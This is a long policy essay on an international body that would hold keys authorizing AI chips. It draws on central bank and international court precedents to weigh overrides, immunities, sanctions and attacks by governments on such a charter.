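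Some evidence, such as instructions for making a weapon, should stay secret for more than a year. But companies and governments will always find reasons for further delay, so the default should be to publish. If two of the three key holders had to vote every year to keep a document secret, it would become public unless someone could still defend withholding it.

An open letter like the British one could help expose a key holder that had quietly given in to the companies. The charter could require the members to publish one whenever they signed despite a listed event. After the Hugging Face break-in, they would have had to explain on July 27 why they believed OpenAI had stopped the model. When another version turned up two days later, everyone could have seen which assurance the members had relied on.

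### An override that works in one direction

An override could force the members to sign or force them to stop the chips. The two powers carry very different risks.

If governments could force a signature, the ministers whose temptation justified delegation would have the last word. Suppose a developer thinks the members have a 50 percent chance of ordering a pause, and that governments would reverse it with probability *q*. The chance of a pause that lasts is then

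*0.5(1 − q)*

In the earlier example, the developer went ahead with the risky system when the chance of a pause was below one third. Here, the chance of a pause falls below that level once *q* is above one third, so even an override that governments would probably not use could remove the deterrent.

A power to force a stop would be more dangerous than a power to force a restart. If each of three governments could order its own key holder to refuse, any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI compute. If each government had an independent 5 percent chance of misusing this power in any year, at least one would do so in about 14 percent of years, or once every seven years. Forcing a restart would be harder because all three holders would have to sign. If all three had refused and each government had an independent 50 percent chance of making its own holder sign, the chips would restart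 only one time in eight.

Governments also have little need for a power to force a stop. A government can halt data centers on its own territory by ordinary law, and several governments can do so together. An override would only add the ability to halt data centers outside their own territory.

A charter might therefore allow an override only to end a pause, on terms borrowed from the four central bank laws:

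1. The members' refusal stands for eight weeks, and no government can reverse it in that time.
2. After that, two thirds of the participating governments, acting together, may order all three key holders to sign.
3. They publish the order with their reasons and the key holders' reply, and state that they accept responsibility for the result.
4. The order lapses after 28 days unless the legislatures of those governments approve it, and after three months in any case.

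Eight weeks is a guess. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and METR published their investigations within six weeks of the first public disclosure, so governments would have had at least those reports to read in that time. The legislators who vote should also have access to the confidential file, perhaps through a small committee in each country. Otherwise they would be overruling a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

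These terms would give up much of the deterrent, because a developer who expected governments to end every pause after eight weeks would risk only eight weeks of income. That seems acceptable if the keys exist mainly for the largest dangers, where a pause is meant to stop something rather than to discourage investment. Governments would also need a two-thirds majority to restart the chips, so a long pause could continue without their active consent if too few of them were willing to take the blame for ending it.

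The Canadian governor's threat to resign discourages the government from issuing a directive, but the same threat would backfire in a key holder. An empty seat there has the same effect as a vote to keep signing, so a government that wanted permits would welcome the resignation. The charter should let members who object stay in office, publish their objection and leave the signing to a technical officer. Each permit signed this way should carry a public mark showing that governments ordered it.

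## Placing the body under a treaty, as with the BIS and the ECB

The British Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence with an ordinary act. If a key holder's charter were part of one country's law, that country's legislature could likewise change the charter's rules on appointments, dismissal and override. If the charter were part of a treaty, no single legislature could change it. For example, lifting the EU's ban on giving instructions to the ECB would require a treaty amendment ratified by all 27 member states, including those that do not use the euro.

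A treaty can also protect a body from the country where it has its offices. The host grants it immunities, which are promises not to search its premises, seize its property or prosecute its staff for their official work. The BIS has had both kinds of protection since the 1930s and has come under serious pressure several times.

### How the law protects the BIS

Governments founded the BIS at a conference in The Hague in January 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan that it would grant the bank a charter and would not repeal or amend it without their agreement. The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes the bank's statutes valid even if they conflict with a later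 Swiss law. It also protects the bank's assets from seizure in peace and in war.

Central banks own all the BIS's shares and vote in proportion to the shares issued in their countries. Private investors held some shares, without votes, until 2001, when the BIS bought them out for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Several of them took the bank to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's BIS Arbitral Tribunal, a standing panel that the 1930 agreements had created. The panel upheld the buyout but raised the price to almost 24,000 francs. A key holder would need a similar panel, because immunity from ordinary courts would otherwise leave people it had wronged with nowhere to bring a claim.

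The BIS statutes, collected in its *Textes fondamentaux* (2019), give automatic board seats to the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the British, French, German, Italian and Belgian central banks. These six choose one more director, and the board may elect up to 11 other governors. Government officials cannot be directors unless they run a central bank. The BIS may not lend to governments, and a similar prohibition has the best record in the inflation studies. The BIS must also put part of its banking profits into reserves.

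Even small changes to the BIS statutes can take years. Shareholders voted in November 2016 to reduce the European share of the board, and the change took effect in 2019. The governments of the six founding states first had to approve it, according to Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity*. Such a delay would help protect a key holder's dismissal rules from being weakened, but it would be dangerous for the list of AI events that can justify a pause, which governments would have to update much faster. The list should therefore go in an annex with its own, easier amendment procedure.

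Under Switzerland's 1987 headquarters agreement with the BIS, Swiss police may not enter the bank's buildings without its consent, its archives are inviolable, and it may send messages in code. The agreement also protects directors on official business from arrest unless they are caught committing a crime, and staff keep their immunity for official acts after they leave. Most international organizations have similar clauses, but a key holder would depend on them more than most of them do, because a police search could expose its secret key or make it unusable.

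These protections apply only in Switzerland. The BIS's legal overview lists separate agreements for its offices in Hong Kong, Mexico, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and Canada. The French agreement entered into force 16 months after the two sides concluded it. A key holder with inspectors or backup equipment in several countries would have to start negotiating similar agreements long before it signed its first permit.

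### The Basel Committee's standards

The BIS also houses the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a separate group of central bankers and regulators. Central bank governors set it up in 1974 after Herstatt, a German bank, failed. The committee sets standards on matters such as how much capital banks should hold, but they aren't legally binding until countries adopt them.

The Basel Committee completed the Basel III standards in December 2017. Britain later postponed the main part until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. A country that applies a strict standard first may lose business to countries that wait.

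A key holder that could only recommend a pause would have the same problem. The hardware lock avoids this problem in an emergency because the chips stop without a further decision by governments. But governments would first have to pass laws requiring the lock, and each would have a reason to let the others go first.

### The BIS under pressure, 1939 to 2024

In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and Germany forced the Czechoslovak central bank to order a transfer of about 23 metric tons of gold. The BIS held this gold for the Czechoslovak bank in London, in its own account at the Bank of England. Johan Beyen, the BIS president, considered the order formally valid, and the BIS moved the gold to the account it kept for Germany's Reichsbank. The governor of the Bank of France wanted to stop the transfer, but Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, refused to help because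 he thought politics should stay out of the BIS.

The treaty protections that kept the BIS independent also made the transfer harder to stop, which helped Germany take the gold of the country it had just occupied. A 1936 protocol had confirmed that the BIS's immunities covered assets that others held on its behalf. Sir John Simon, Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that government lawyers believed the agreements barred Britain from interfering. Britain did freeze about 27 tons of gold that the Czechoslovak bank held at the Bank of England in its own name.

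Like the order that Beyen accepted, a digital signature can be valid even when the signer was under threat. A charter should state when a vote does not count, for example if a government is detaining a member or a foreign army has occupied the host country.

The bank's dealings with Germany almost ended it. In July 1944, at the Bretton Woods conference that designed the IMF and the World Bank, the Allied governments adopted a Norwegian proposal to liquidate the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". But the central banks held the votes, and several in Europe wanted to keep the bank. Under today's statutes, liquidation requires three quarters of the votes at a general meeting. In 1948 the BIS handed over about 3.7 tons of looted gold that it had received from Germany during the war, and the governments dropped their demand.

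The BIS again kept its independence, this time with a better result, since it went on to run the payment arrangements that helped revive trade in postwar Europe. Its usefulness probably did more to save it than its legal status did. A key holder would provide no comparable service in quiet years, and the companies that depended on its signature would mostly see it as a threat, so it might have few defenders if a group of governments decided to close it.

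After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its services and meetings, and said it would not be used to get around sanctions. The decision was defensible, because giving Russia access to its reserves would have helped pay for the war. But it does not show independence from the large Western governments, whose policy the BIS followed. The BIS has little room under its statutes to do otherwise, since a central bank can block BIS operations in its own currency, as the Federal Reserve could have done for dollars and the ECB for euros.

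The last episode is harder to judge. The BIS had worked with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and later Saudi Arabia, on mBridge, a system for international payments in digital versions of national currencies. Such a system could let countries avoid the dollar and American sanctions. In October 2024, Russia used a summit of the BRICS countries to promote payment systems beyond Western control. A week later, on October 31, Agustín Carstens, the general manager of the BIS, announced that it was leaving the project. He said that the partners could now continue alone and that politics had nothing to do with the decision.

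Carstens may have been telling the whole truth, and outsiders cannot tell whether the BIS remained independent. Leaving mBridge distanced the BIS from a possible tool for evading sanctions. But the other central banks kept the project, and the BIS lost most of its influence over how they would use it.

The BIS's record suggests that it can resist a government without support among its main members, such as Norway after the war, but not the main members acting together. For a key holder, the main members would be the countries with the most AI compute. If they all wanted the permits to continue, treaty status alone would probably not keep the chips off for long.

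### The Latvian governor who got his job back

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the country's central bank governor, on suspicion of bribery. It released him but barred him from his duties. Reuters reported that the ban left Latvia without a vote on the ECB's policy council, where he sat as a euro-area governor.

EU law allows a country to dismiss its central bank governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor and the ECB can both challenge a dismissal at the EU's Court of Justice, and both have done so. René Smits, a specialist in central bank law, explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that this is unusual because someone who objects to a national measure normally has to go to a national court, which may then ask the EU court how to interpret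 EU law. In *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker*, Smits adds that these challenges were the first since the provision entered the treaty in 1993.

The judges first held that a temporary ban counted as a dismissal, as The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reported. Otherwise, a government could suspend a governor for years without dismissing him. After the hearing, the judges asked Latvia for the documents behind its decision, and none contained evidence against Rimsevics. They annulled the ban on February 26, 2019, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019).

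Latvia complied, and the governor returned to work (*Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia*, The Baltic Times). The prime minister, Krišjānis Kariņš, called the ruling an unexpected precedent and thought it pointless to blame anyone. The protection worked because a court outside Latvia already had the power to decide the case and because Latvia obeyed it. As a small country that relies on the EU for trade and money, Latvia had good reasons to obey. Poland was less willing to do so in 2021, when the same court ordered it to suspend a body that disciplined judges. The court then fined Poland 1 million euros a day.

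Rimšēvičs served until his term ended in December 2019. In 2021 the EU court ruled that a governor's immunity does not extend to bribery, and in December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charges and appealed. The conviction does not make the 2019 ruling wrong, because Latvia had not shown its evidence when it barred him. But the strong protection gave a man whom judges later found guilty ten more months in office.

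Prosecutors may prefer to keep their evidence secret during an investigation, so the panel of foreign judges suggested earlier for key holders should be able to examine it in private. The panel would also need to work quickly. The EU court took 53 weeks, even longer than the American courts had taken in Lisa Cook's case.

No court has this kind of authority over the countries that matter most for AI. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A treaty on chip keys could name a tribunal and require every participant to accept its rulings, but a powerful country might still ignore a ruling that kept its data centers offline.

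American companies could also sue the key holder in US courts. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that international organizations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally does not cover commercial activity. Refusing a permit does not seem commercial, but with losses this large, some company would argue that it is. The treaty should spell out the key holder's immunity instead of relying on general American law.

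### AI has no independent members to bring together

Much of the BIS's independence comes from that of its member central banks. A finance minister who wants to influence it has to work through a central bank governor, who in many countries can refuse. This protection is imperfect, since China's central bank answers to its government and Turkey's has repeatedly given way to its president. But most of the governors who take part in the BIS already have some protection in their national posts.

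No comparable independent institutions exist for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department. If the heads of such institutes governed a key holder, their ministers could replace them or tell them how to vote. A rule like the BIS's ban on government officials serving as directors would exclude nearly all of these institute heads.

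The treaty itself would have to guarantee the members' independence, as the EU treaties do for the six members of the ECB's Executive Board. The ECB is therefore the better model for the members' legal position, and the BIS is the better model for premises, immunities and money. If the body copied the BIS's board, its members would be civil servants, even though it would look independent.

The BIS already has no military affiliation, but giving it one of the keys would require changing its statutes, which limit it to cooperation among central banks and to international finance. That change would need the agreement of the founding governments, which do not include the United States or China. Giving the BIS a key would also bring the fight over AI into a bank that central banks rely on for other things, much as holding an American key would endanger the Federal Reserve.

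The best-known proposal to base AI governance on a financial institution is less ambitious. In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for threats to the financial system. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and the BIS hosts it.

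Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the new board to pool expertise, prepare for AI crises and help national regulators contain them. A separate scientific body would inform governments about AI, and the United States and China would work on something like arms control. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to take part, because they control so much of the technology and know the most about it.

The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, but it can coordinate a response because the officials who attend have powers at home. The officials on an AI board would currently have few such powers. The board could still help governments agree on the list of dangerous events and share what their inspectors find. It should not hold a key, because companies that help to run it would be too close to a decision about their own chips, and the ministries would bring back the pressure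 that independence is meant to remove.

### What sanctions do to an international court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has a treaty, 125 member states and immunities in the Netherlands, and a key holder placed under a treaty would have a similar arrangement. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

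President Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor soon after returning to office in 2025. By late November 2026 his administration had sanctioned 13 current and former staff, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). They included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. Sanctioned people cannot enter the United States or use American financial services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, said in late 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that a hotel booking in France had been canceled because he had made it through an American website.

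On October 9, 2026, the administration sanctioned the court as a whole. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that companies have six months to end their dealings with the court, which will then lose access to American banks, American technology companies and the dollar. Canada, Japan, Britain and five EU countries objected in a joint statement. Three of the court's judges are suing the American government over the sanctions against them.

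The sanctions do not violate the immunities that the Netherlands granted. Dutch police have not searched the court or arrested anyone. Immunities restrain the governments that grant them, but sanctions work through banks, software suppliers and partners that fear losing their American business. One project to provide medical services to victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organization withdrew.

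The Netherlands, which hosts the court, has struggled to help. In November its foreign minister said finding a way to keep the court's payments moving was "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but the minister has called it the "nuclear option". Companies subject to both the statute and US sanctions would have to break one or the other, and many earn more in the United States than they could from the court.

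The sanctions have also created pressure to change the court's rules. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that Washington wants the court to judge only citizens of member states, and that some diplomats have privately said its power to prosecute the leaders of nonmember states could be "clarified". Seven countries announced their withdrawal within a year, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. But on December 7 the members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group for talks and did not adopt the American demands (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). The court has so far kept its formal independence, though the main sanctions do not take effect until April 7, 2027.

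The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne told Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, that the administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", a trial run for other bodies. A key holder that had just switched off most American data centers would be a more tempting target than a court that has never tried an American.

### Preparing a key holder for sanctions

Sanctions against a whole key holder would not produce the missing signature, and if they disabled the computers that sign the permits, the chips would stay off even after its members changed their minds. A government that wanted permits would do better to sanction the members personally and offer to lift the sanctions once they signed. It could do this within a day of the first refusal. Under the finding mandate, it would need to change only a few votes at each key holder that refused.

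The key holder could prepare by keeping its two-year reserve in several currencies, paying its members through the host country's central bank and avoiding American software for anything essential. Depositing the reserve at the BIS would help less than the immunity of BIS deposits suggests, because the BIS followed the Western sanctions in 2022. The host and its neighbors should also pass any blocking law before the first permit is issued, since the Dutch have had to look for solutions with the deadline already running.

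Computing would be hardest to replace, because the best public AI models for searching the companies' files are American. The members could keep an open-weight model on their own machines. It would be some months behind the best models, but no supplier could switch it off.

Giving the members immunity would not protect the lock inside the chips. If the American government told Nvidia to sell new chips without the lock, or to send out an update that disabled it, the members could keep their key safe and still have no control over those chips. Manufacturers could make the lock impossible to change after a chip leaves the factory, but then they could never repair it. The treaty would also have to bind the places that design and make the chips. These include Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones and which most governments do not recognize as a state.

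Any country can leave a treaty, so the notice period matters. A country can leave the ICC one year after giving notice. Buterin's pause could last two years, so with the same notice period, a country that gave notice on the first day could leave halfway through. A notice period of three years would outlast the pause, and the departing country's existing chips would still need the signatures. The country could breach the treaty by no longer enforcing the requirement for new chips before then, but it would take time to build up a large stock of chips that don't need signatures.

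The host country could not produce a permit alone, but it could stop the chips by shutting one building. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing a key into five shares, kept in five countries, so that any three can produce the signature. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of being out of service in a given week, a key kept at one site would be unavailable in 5 percent of weeks, and a divided key in about 0.1 percent. A host that raided its site would get only one share, so it could neither sign a permit nor prevent one.

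## Testing the charter against a crisis

Suppose a key holder has refused to sign, most of the world's AI chips have stopped, and a powerful government wants them running again. The charter gives key holders long terms, their own funding and a tribunal, but no police to enforce its rules. A government could break every one of those rules if nobody with influence objected. Central banks have the same weakness, and economists disagree about how much of the banks' protection comes from the law and how much comes from people who gain by defending them.

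### Who defends a central bank

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that a central bank stays independent where the financial sector opposes inflation and has enough influence to act on that opposition. He began from a gap in the theory of time inconsistency. If a government cannot commit itself to low inflation, it is not obvious why it could commit to leaving the central bank alone. Because lowering inflation puts people out of work, somebody will always have a reason to attack the bank, so the bank needs allies with a reason to protect it.

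Bankers are well suited to defending a central bank's independence. Unexpected inflation hurts American bank shares more than most other shares. Bankers also advise governments on monetary policy, hire former central bankers and supply some of the candidates for governor. Savers and pensioners dislike inflation too, but they are much harder to organize.

Posen could not measure the financial sector's opposition directly, so he built an index from four conditions that should make it stronger or weaker:

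*Opposition = U + R + F − P*

*U* is 1 if banks may combine lending with business such as securities or insurance, which gives the whole sector similar interests. *R* is 1 if someone other than the central bank supervises the banks, because banks supervised by the central bank use their lobbying to fight it. *F* is 1 in a federal country, where lobbyists have more ways to influence policy. *P* is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, since a fragmented parliament is more attentive to local interests.

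In 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, a one-standard-deviation increase in this index was associated with a legal independence score 0.10 higher and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he included the index, legal independence no longer helped to explain inflation. The results were weaker when he added 15 developing countries.

The index is crude. Its highest score, 2.81 for Belgium in the 1980s, implies that two random Belgian legislators had at most a 19 percent chance of belonging to different parties, which is hard to believe of a parliament with about a dozen parties. The later studies that follow each country over time also suggest that the law has an effect of its own. But they do not contradict his more modest claim that a legal protection lasts longer when a strong group wants to keep it.

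His example of the opposite case was Brazil, where banks had invested in automation and branches to cope with hyperinflation and made large profits from it. He expected such banks to support continued inflation, and thought this might explain why Brazil had struggled to end it. Yet the currency that Brazil introduced in 1994 ended the hyperinflation even though bank profits fell, so an industry that profits from a bad policy can evidently fail to preserve it.

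### How investors reacted to attacks on the Federal Reserve

*Fed Chair Powell might have quietly won Trump's one-sided war* (Pringle, 2025) reports that in April 2025 President Trump backed away from threats to dismiss Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, after a period of market volatility. In July, reports that he might dismiss Powell circulated for about an hour before he denied them. *For one hour, investors got a taste of a new world* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the S&P 500 share index lost 0.6 percent in that time. The yield on two-year government bonds was at one point down 0.08 percentage points on the day, while the 30-year yield jumped by more than 0.10 points to 5.07 percent. Investors apparently expected lower interest rates soon and more inflation or risk later. Higher long-term yields work against a president who wants cheap borrowing, because they influence the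 cost of mortgages.

Investors reacted much less to the criminal investigation of Powell in January 2026. The dollar fell 0.32 percent (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks investors stayed calm because they saw senators, business leaders and former officials come to Powell's defense (Furman (2026), in *Fed Independence*). If he is right, investors are an unreliable defense, because they don't sell when they expect an attack to fail, and the attacker then faces little market pressure to stop.

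Two recent studies measured these reactions more systematically. In one, which Nagel presented in April 2026, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau of the Bundesbank collected Trump's social media posts and selected press reports about the Federal Reserve since his return to office. They recorded how bond yields, share prices, gold and the dollar moved around each one, and used a statistical model to estimate the later effects. Bond yields fell, as they would if investors expected easier money. But easier money normally raises share prices, and these fell too, while volatility rose, gold became more expensive and the dollar weakened. Expected inflation did not rise. Frankovic and Karau conclude that investors were moving out of American assets, and Nagel attributes this to worry about the country's institutions.

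Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, found much milder effects over a longer period. They used three language models to sort about 11,700 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025, and identified 923 events in which politicians commented on the Federal Reserve. Each time politicians pressed for lower rates, the expected interest rate fell by about 0.01 percentage points, equivalent to a 4-percentage-point rise in the chance of a cut at the next meeting. The effect disappeared beyond three months. The dollar fell slightly, but volatility and expected inflation did not change.

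The two results fit together if investors distinguish between criticism and a threat to the institution. Ordinary criticism does a president almost no harm and slightly lowers the expected rate. Bianchi (2019) similarly found that Trump's first-term tweets lowered the expected rate by about 0.10 percentage points in total. Only the attacks since 2025 seem to have caused a flight from American assets. But the Bundesbank study covers little more than a year of one presidency, when other worries about American policy may have made investors unusually nervous.

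Even a strong reaction only delays the next attempt. About a month after the July episode, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, credits Powell's public reply to the investigation with rallying support but finds Congress's limited response troubling. He thinks independence in a democracy ultimately depends on political support, which the law can only reinforce. So far that support has been enough. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026, Trump called its board "hostile" but defended Kevin Warsh, the chair he had chosen (Carter, 2026, *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*).

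### Who would defend a key holder

The rest of this test is inference from the central bank cases. When a president threatens the Federal Reserve, share prices may fall, which sometimes restrains the government. If a president threatened members of the key-holding body after they had stopped the chips, the shares of chipmakers and AI companies would probably rise, because investors would expect the chips to start again. That reaction would encourage the government to keep up the pressure.

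The amounts at stake are also far larger. A quarter-point rise in interest rates adds $1,000 a year to the cost of a $400,000 variable-rate mortgage, and the committee can reverse it about six weeks later. A pause would halt an industry at once. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Nvidia's data center sales averaged more than $8 billion a week in its latest quarter. Signatures from all three holders would restart the chips immediately but would not revive companies that had gone bankrupt during the pause.

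Key holders could not buy off this opposition. The 0.1 percent levy described earlier would raise about $431 million a year, which would replace only a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The same traits that make bankers good defenders of a central bank would make AI companies effective opponents of a key holder. There are few of them, they want the same thing during a pause, and governments depend on them for technical advice. Inspections would add to their resentment, if Posen is right about banks and their supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement about pacing AI, but supporting a future ability to slow down is much easier than defending a key holder whose refusal to authorize chips has just cut off their income.

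Rival governments may be the key holders' best available allies. If the United States disabled the lock in its own chips, China's chips would stay off until China did the same, so each government would have a strong reason to object if the other prepared to cheat. But the same rivalry makes the arrangement fragile, because once one government had disabled its lock, the other would have little reason to keep its own.

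Owners of hardware outside the scheme would also gain from a pause, because the price of computing would rise sharply. They fit Posen's description of a small group with a lot of money at stake, and they would lobby hard for the members. But they would lobby just as hard for unnecessary pauses, so a sensible key holder would avoid relying on them.

That leaves voters who fear an AI catastrophe, and the researchers and campaigners who share their concern. They would be numerous but scattered, like the savers and pensioners who dislike inflation. They might matter most in the first weeks, when the event that led to the refusal was still in the news.

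### The odds with three signatures

The three-signature rule reduces the need for brave members, because a needed pause fails only if every holder gives way. Suppose each holder has a 50 percent chance of giving way to pressure to keep signing, independently of the others. The chance that a needed stop is blocked is

*0.5³ = 12.5 percent*

If each holder has a 5 percent chance of giving way to pressure to withhold its signature in a crisis, the chance of an unwanted stop is

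*1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent*

The 50 and 5 percent are assumptions, chosen because the companies and governments that want permits would probably push much harder than those that want a stop. The table applies the same figures to other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Unwanted stop (%) | Needed stop blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5 | 50 |
| Three holders, all must sign | 14 | 12.5 |
| Three holders, any two signatures are enough | 0.7 | 50 |
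| Five holders, all must sign | 23 | 3 |
| Three holders, all must sign, but one government sways them together | 5 | 50 |

The last row is the same as the first because three holders that one government can sway together give no more protection than a single holder. Making each holder somewhat braver would help much less than making them independent of one another. If the same government could still sway all three together, reducing the chance of giving way from 50 to 40 percent would leave needed stops blocked 40 percent of the time. If the holders were no braver but fully independent, needed stops would be blocked 12.5 percent of the time.

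The holders are unlikely to decide fully independently. One government could threaten all three sets of members with sanctions, and all three would read the same news. If one government could sway the holders together in half of crises, and they decided independently in the other half, a needed stop would be blocked about 31 percent of the time.

These figures treat a crisis as a single decision, but a pause requires a refusal every week. Suppose all three holders refuse at first, and each then has a 10 percent chance per week of giving in permanently. The chance that at least one is still refusing is about 82 percent after eight weeks, 18 percent after six months and 1 percent after a year. For an even chance of a one-year pause, each holder's weekly chance of giving in would need to be about 3 percent. A charter strong enough for a short pause could easily be too weak for the one to two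 years Buterin had in mind.

### Six attacks on one charter

The charter tested here combines the main suggestions made so far. A treaty sets up three key holders with seven members each, and no government appoints more than two members of any holder. Stopping the chips requires a finding by five members. A panel of foreign judges must approve any dismissal. A levy and a two-year reserve cover the holders' costs. Governments can override a refusal only after eight weeks and by a two-thirds majority. Each key is split into five shares held in five countries, and any three shares are enough to sign.

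| Attack | Central bank feature that answers it | How well it works here |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing members | For-cause protection and an outside court | Well, if the government obeys the court |
| Cutting the budget | The bank's own income and reserves | Well, for about two years |
| Prosecuting members | Immunity for official acts, and publicity | Partly |
| Passing an emergency law | Treaty status and a formal override | Only by delaying it |
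| Seizing the key | Immunity of premises and assets | Poorly, but dividing the key helps |
| Replacing the chips' trusted software | None | Not at all |

Central bank law handles dismissal better than any other attack, as the cases of Cook and the Latvian governor suggest. But the five-vote rule creates a weakness. If exactly five members supported the finding, a government could defeat it by removing one of them, and it would also fail if one resigned out of fear. The charter could let a finding stand for eight weeks unless five members voted to withdraw it. The finding would then survive the loss of one member during those eight weeks, and the members could still correct a mistake.

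A budget cut would be too slow to end a pause, because the members could pay their staff from the reserve for two years.

Prosecution is harder to resist, because a treaty can protect members from charges over their votes but not over an old tax return or mortgage application. Furman argues that the investigation of Powell backfired because so many people came to his defense. Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026) reported that a judge had blocked the investigation before prosecutors gave up. Members who had just shut down a large part of the economy could expect less sympathy. A prosecutor who charged one of them might well be popular, so publicity could help the government instead of the member. The safest members would be those who lived, and kept their families and savings, outside the country that wanted the permits.

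In an emergency, a parliament could set an interest rate by statute and banks would follow it, but it could not produce a digital signature that way, so the chips would stay off even if the law ordered them turned on. A treaty would not prevent such a law. In the United States, for example, courts apply a later act of Congress even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty. The override might make the law less tempting by offering governments a legal way to end the pause, but only if they were willing to wait eight weeks and could persuade enough other governments.

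The law's real purpose would be to let the government take control of the key or the chips. Because the key is divided, the government would gain little by raiding one site. It would therefore target the chips, most of which would be in privately owned data centers that it could enter or give orders to. It could also order the manufacturer to send an update that disabled the lock. The manufacturer's update key would in effect be a fourth authorization key, held by a company that would lose money every week the chips were off.

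The central bank model does not help here, because a central bank's power does not depend on a device in somebody else's building. The defense would have to be technical. For example, the trusted chip could accept an update only if all three key holders had signed it as well. Technicians might still replace the trusted chips by hand. That would take time in a large data center, but a government would not need to unlock every machine. A small share of them might be enough to continue the project that had caused the alarm.

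Some of the same methods would work more easily for a government that wanted to stop the chips. It could not force a finding by dismissing members, but it could stop the chips everywhere by destroying or jamming three of the five sites that hold one key. Central bank law does not address such attacks either. The holders could keep spare shares in more countries, though each additional site would give thieves another place to steal one.

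### Signs that protection is failing

A government that planned ahead would avoid an open attack and weaken the key holder in quiet years. Furman expects the same danger for the Federal Reserve. He estimates that a committed president could transform it within six to eight years through appointments. A friendly majority on the board might then even dismiss regional bank presidents. Besides early departures and private meetings with officials, outsiders could watch for these signs:

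- Governments replace experts with former aides or party allies, or leave seats empty for months.
- The signing office keeps its budget while the inspectors lose staff or access to companies.
- Manufacturers send out updates to the trusted chip that the key holders have not examined.
- Governments grant exemptions for military or "research" chips, or let stocks of chips without the lock build up.
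- A government ignores a minor ruling by the panel of judges, and the others say nothing.
- Share prices or betting odds move when a minister criticizes the members.

The last sign is whether political pressure changes what investors expect. Baretti and colleagues found that pressure moved interest rate expectations more when the Federal Reserve's board was politically aligned with the administration. If investors thought the members holding the chip authorization keys would ignore a minister, a critical speech should not change the odds they give of the members refusing a permit. Traders could bet on those odds even in years when the members signed every permit, which would give outsiders some of the information that the signing record lacks. But the effect on interest rates was tiny, and Baretti and colleagues needed nearly four decades of news to measure it, so outsiders watching a new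 key holder would probably notice only a large loss of confidence.

These checks could also miss the most dangerous kind of member, one who only appears independent. According to Edwards, Paul Donovan of the bank UBS told clients in July 2025 that markets and the Federal Reserve itself would probably ignore an obvious "political stooge" as chair. He worried more about someone who looked independent but acted as the president's spokesperson. A key holder with three such members could pass every check on this list and still be unable to reach five votes.
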